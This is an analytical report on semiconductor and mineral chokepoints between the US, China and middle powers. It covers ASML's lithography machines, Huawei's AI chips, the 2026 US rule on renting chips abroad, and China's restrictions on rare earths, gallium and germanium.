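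China had time to stock up on ASML's machines. Its share of the company's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023, partly because Dutch licences allowed some shipments to continue after the first restrictions. Several former US officials told Dylan they should have acted sooner. Machines are also better to stockpile than gas or metal because a factory can use them for many years. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026), ASML machines already in China produce every advanced chip the country makes.

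China now has its own immersion machine. Potkin (2026) identified the maker as Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai. The company reportedly planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML delivers roughly 130 a year. Potkin's source said the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. Many of the Chinese machine's critical parts come from Japan, so another government could still restrict them.

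EUV is much further away. A prototype in Shenzhen had produced EUV light but no chips by August 2026. The government wants chips from it by 2028, though people familiar with the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that in October the start-up Langdao Silex showed a separate 15-watt light source. ASML's production sources deliver about 600 watts, 40 times as much.

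Experts interviewed for Jo's *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026) doubt that China will have a viable EUV machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suggests that China publicises prototypes partly to persuade other governments that their restrictions are pointless. Even if China meets its 2028 target, it will have gone nine years without EUV.

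Denial has lasted longest for lithography machines, but Chinese firms have made real progress in replacing other equipment. Tom's Hardware reports that domestic firms supplied 35% of Chinese chip factories' equipment purchases in 2025. The figure was above 40% for etching and thin-film deposition but only 18% for lithography, where the domestic machines were mostly for older chips and packaging. Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, overtook the American firm KLA to become the world's fifth-largest equipment maker by sales.

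ASML has lost relatively little so far. China's share of its machine sales is forecast to fall from 41% in 2024 to 20% in 2026, but ASML expects its total revenue to grow from €28.3 billion to €43–45 billion over the same period. If machines remain the same proportion of revenue, its machine sales to China would fall by only about a quarter.

### AI chips

NVIDIA had about 90% of China's market for AI computing before export controls, according to Epoch AI. That share has since collapsed. *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Huawei expects its AI chip sales to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, based on orders from companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

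Relaxing controls doesn't necessarily bring customers back, because their government may not want them to depend again on a supplier that has cut them off once. In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security replaced its presumption against exporting chips such as NVIDIA's H200 to China with case-by-case review, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The new rule requires an outside laboratory to test every shipment and applicants to list certain remote users. By then, the Chinese government was also discouraging its companies from buying NVIDIA's chips.

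Huawei's growth supports the view that denying access to a supply step creates rivals, but Huawei still produces far less than NVIDIA. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as NVIDIA in 2026. CFR expects Huawei's output to fall relative to NVIDIA's, from 5% in 2025 to 2% in 2027, even if Huawei increases production from 800,000 chips to four million.

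The step that limits Huawei has also changed. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 80,000 in 2027, and estimated that Huawei's accelerators would need at most 20,000. But each accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch AI identifies as the current limit. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of NVIDIA's until 2028. Epoch AI expects that as memory production grows, the main limit will become the weaker performance of Huawei's chips, which it thinks will trail NVIDIA's by three to four years through 2030.

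The gap between Chinese and American models is much smaller. In early 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed by about seven months on average since 2023. The best Chinese models were still some months behind at the end of the year.

This is less surprising than it looks. Suppose the leading lab uses four times as much computing each year, while better methods halve the computing needed to reach any given ability. A lab that wants to match last year's leading model then needs only an eighth of what the leader uses now. In general,

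lag in years = log(leader's computing / follower's computing) / log 8

| Leader's advantage in computing | Follower's lag |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 months |
| 8 times | 12 months |
| 25 times | 19 months |

Somala and Bye estimate that NVIDIA produces about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. If Chinese labs had 25 times less computing power for their largest training runs but learned about better methods as quickly as everyone else, they would be just over a year and a half behind.

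The actual lag is shorter partly because Chinese labs do not rely on Huawei alone. They also use NVIDIA chips that they bought earlier or rent abroad, and some train their models on the answers of stronger ones, a technique called distillation. A large advantage in chips may therefore produce only a modest lead in models, but the small gap between models does not show that chip controls have failed.

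### Renting chips abroad

Before November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it could not import. A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts such rentals. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to bring controls on remote access into line with those on physical shipments.

Under the rule, exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies based in China or certain other countries, or to their subsidiaries elsewhere. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million across a data centre or a group of linked ones. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes.

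NVIDIA's H100, released in 2022, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. At 40% of capacity, 760 H100s would take about ten years to perform the 10²⁶ operations at which California's law applies. Without a licence, a developer can therefore run smaller jobs but would find it very hard to train a frontier model.

Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned buyers. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals are contestable. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January.

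Two Chinese developers already expect delays. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. With a year between releases, its newest model would be six months old on average, instead of three. Its users would be even further behind if the new releases were also weaker.

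The other developer, Z.AI, missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. But the rule had only just taken effect, and one source partly blamed American companies' defences against distillation. The same source said the rule could push the release into 2027. Meanwhile, Z.AI released a model built on an existing one with 750 billion parameters, and says a new design lets it match models three to four times as large. If that is right, the shortage is also leading Z.AI to use chips more efficiently.

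Huawei's memory supply will probably determine how long the restriction on renting NVIDIA chips to Chinese labs remains effective. Labs that lose access will want more chips from Huawei, which cannot yet make nearly enough. The restriction also reduces oversight, since cloud providers can't monitor labs they no longer serve.

### Gallium, germanium and rare earths

China has used its own chokepoints in return. In August 2023, it began requiring export licences for gallium and for germanium, another metal used in some chips. In December 2024, a day after the United States announced new chip controls, China banned exports of both metals to the United States. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them.

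The price of germanium in Europe rose from a little over $1,000 a kilogram at the start of 2023 to almost $5,000 in September 2025. The price of gallium outside China more than doubled. The shortage of magnets did more visible damage. China's magnet exports in May 2025 were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed its Chicago plant for a week that month because it was short of magnets.

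China gained a concession from its rare-earth controls in July 2025, when the United States lifted restrictions on selling it chip-design software as part of a deal to restore supplies. After Presidents Trump and Xi met that October, China suspended a further set of rare-earth controls until 10 November 2026 and its ban on gallium and germanium until 27 November 2026. China kept its licensing system, so it could tighten supply again without passing new rules.

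These restrictions have also encouraged new production. Alcoa plans to recover up to 100 tonnes of gallium a year in Western Australia, with support from the Australian, Japanese and American governments, and the Greek company Metlen plans 50 tonnes by 2028. The world produced about 760 tonnes in 2024. If both projects succeed and Chinese output stays the same, China's share will fall only from 99% to about 83%, but the extra 150 tonnes could be enough to supply chipmakers that can outbid other buyers.

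An older case suggests China's control of rare earths may weaken slowly. In 2010, during a dispute over islands, China cut off rare-earth shipments to Japan. Prices soared, Japan helped finance the Australian producer Lynas, and the American company Molycorp reopened a mine in California. Prices later collapsed, and Molycorp went bankrupt in 2015. Fifteen years after that first restriction, China could still stop car factories. Its share of mining had fallen, but *Artificial Intelligence* gives rare-earth processing an HHI of 8,100, which corresponds to a Chinese share of about 90%.

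High prices attract new suppliers, but those suppliers must survive when prices fall again. Governments can help by guaranteeing a minimum price. In July 2025, the US Department of Defense promised the new owner of the California mine at least $110 a kilogram for its main product for ten years. With such support, China may lose more market share from its recent restrictions than it did from those of 2010, but it is too early to know.

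### What would have happened otherwise

Analysts can measure delays, lost sales and prices, at least roughly, but whether a restriction achieved its purpose depends on what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe.

| Case | Known or reported | Unknown without a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | China has no EUV machines; its toolmakers have grown quickly | How many advanced chips China would make with EUV; how fast its toolmakers would have grown anyway |
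| AI chips | NVIDIA lost most of its Chinese market; Huawei's sales rose | How far behind Chinese models would be with unlimited NVIDIA chips |
| Remote computing | Z.AI missed a release date; Moonshot expects slower releases | How much of any delay is due to the rule |
| Minerals | Prices rose; some factories stopped; companies announced new plants | Which of those plants would have been built anyway |

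For AI chips, even the size of the restriction is uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If Chinese models show little effect, it is therefore hard to tell whether denying chips has little effect or too many chips got through.

If controls speed up substitution, Chinese firms' market share should have risen faster after 2022 in the types of equipment that came under control than in similar types that did not. This comparison would be imperfect, because governments tend to restrict the machines that are hardest to copy, and China directs subsidies to the ones it cannot buy. But it would be better evidence than a prototype announced after a restriction, which might have appeared anyway.

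### Have middle powers gained?

The Netherlands has perhaps the strongest chokepoint of any middle power, but Dylan finds that this gave it little influence over the United States. None of the former US officials Dylan interviewed named the risk of Dutch retaliation as a reason for delaying tougher controls. They mostly said the Biden administration wanted to keep good relations with its allies.

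The United States could ignore the threat because ASML also depends on the United States. The light source in every EUV machine comes from Cymer, ASML's subsidiary in San Diego. American rules can also apply to foreign products made with American technology, a power one official described as a "pistol on the table". If the Netherlands had withheld machines from American customers, it would have damaged ASML, its most important technology company.

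The Dutch got some of what they wanted. They had complained that American equipment was helping China make up for its lack of EUV machines, and in October 2022 the United States restricted that equipment first. US officials presented this as a way to win Dutch support, but Dylan argues that the United States would not have done it unless it expected the controls to work. The evidence consists of former officials' accounts of their own motives, which may understate how much they worried about Dutch reactions at the time.

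Dylan proposes three conditions for real leverage: the other country can't easily replace the product, it would lose more than the supplier from a cut-off, and the supplier can withstand retaliation. The Netherlands met only the first. China seems to have met all three with rare earths in 2025, though it is not a middle power.

Japan tried something similar against South Korea. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, it tightened controls on three materials used to make chips and displays. South Korean chip production continued. Buyers replaced much of the Japanese hydrogen fluoride, a chemical used for etching and cleaning, but kept buying EUV photoresist mainly from Japan. Japan lifted the controls in 2023, after South Korea proposed a way to compensate the victims, though a change of government in Seoul probably did more than the controls to bring about that proposal.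 By then, Japanese hydrogen fluoride makers had lost sales.

*Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026) advises middle powers to keep such leverage as a deterrent, preferably within an alliance, and not to use it routinely. This would avoid losses like those of the Japanese chemical makers. But a deterrent works only if others believe the country might use it, and American officials apparently did not believe that of the Netherlands. Acting within an alliance could make the threat more credible by spreading the harm from retaliation among its members.

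ORF Middle East suggests that Japan, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and India jointly develop an alternative to ASML's machines. These countries have useful materials, factories, capital and engineers, but a new machine would take many years to develop. If it contained American technology, the United States could also restrict its export, as it does with ASML's machines.

So far, middle powers have gained mainly money and jobs. ASML spent €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU. These gains are a good reason to want a company like ASML, even if having one gives the Dutch government little power over the US government.

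### How to tell when a hold is weakening

A ranking of chokepoints can become outdated within three years. In 2022, an analyst studying China's AI chips might have put logic production first. By 2026 the main limit was memory, and in a few more years it may be chip performance. Changes in the law can alter the ranking even faster. In 2026, the United States loosened its controls on selling AI chips to China in January and tightened its controls on renting them in November.

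A new supplier's first few years of output don't help much in predicting when it will catch up. If China makes 20 immersion machines in 2027, it will pass ASML's current output of 130 a year in 2030 by doubling production every year, or in 2035 by adding 15 machines a year. The early figures fit either path, and the supplier has yet to show that it can make even 20.

Control of a supply step can also get stronger over time. Dylan expects ASML to become a more important bottleneck as demand for AI computing grows, because it makes only about 70 EUV machines a year.

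Since market share lags behind technical progress, the measurements below could give earlier warning.

| Measurement | Sign that the hold is weakening | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Working chips per wafer and wafers per hour on the substitute machine | A chipmaker publishes results close to ASML's | No published results for Aishengna's machine |
| Deliveries compared with plans | About 20 immersion machines delivered in 2027 | About five planned for 2026 |
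| Foreign parts in the substitute | Fewer parts that another government could restrict | Many critical parts come from Japan |
| First chips from a Chinese EUV machine | Test wafers before 2028 | None by August 2026 |
| Mineral prices inside and outside China | The gap narrows while restrictions remain | Prices outside China rose sharply after the restrictions |

Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market can overstate their progress. Since the end of 2025, Chinese chipmakers adding capacity have had to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers, so that share will rise even if the machines don't improve. If a chipmaker outside China, free to buy from anyone, chose a Chinese machine, that would be stronger evidence of progress.
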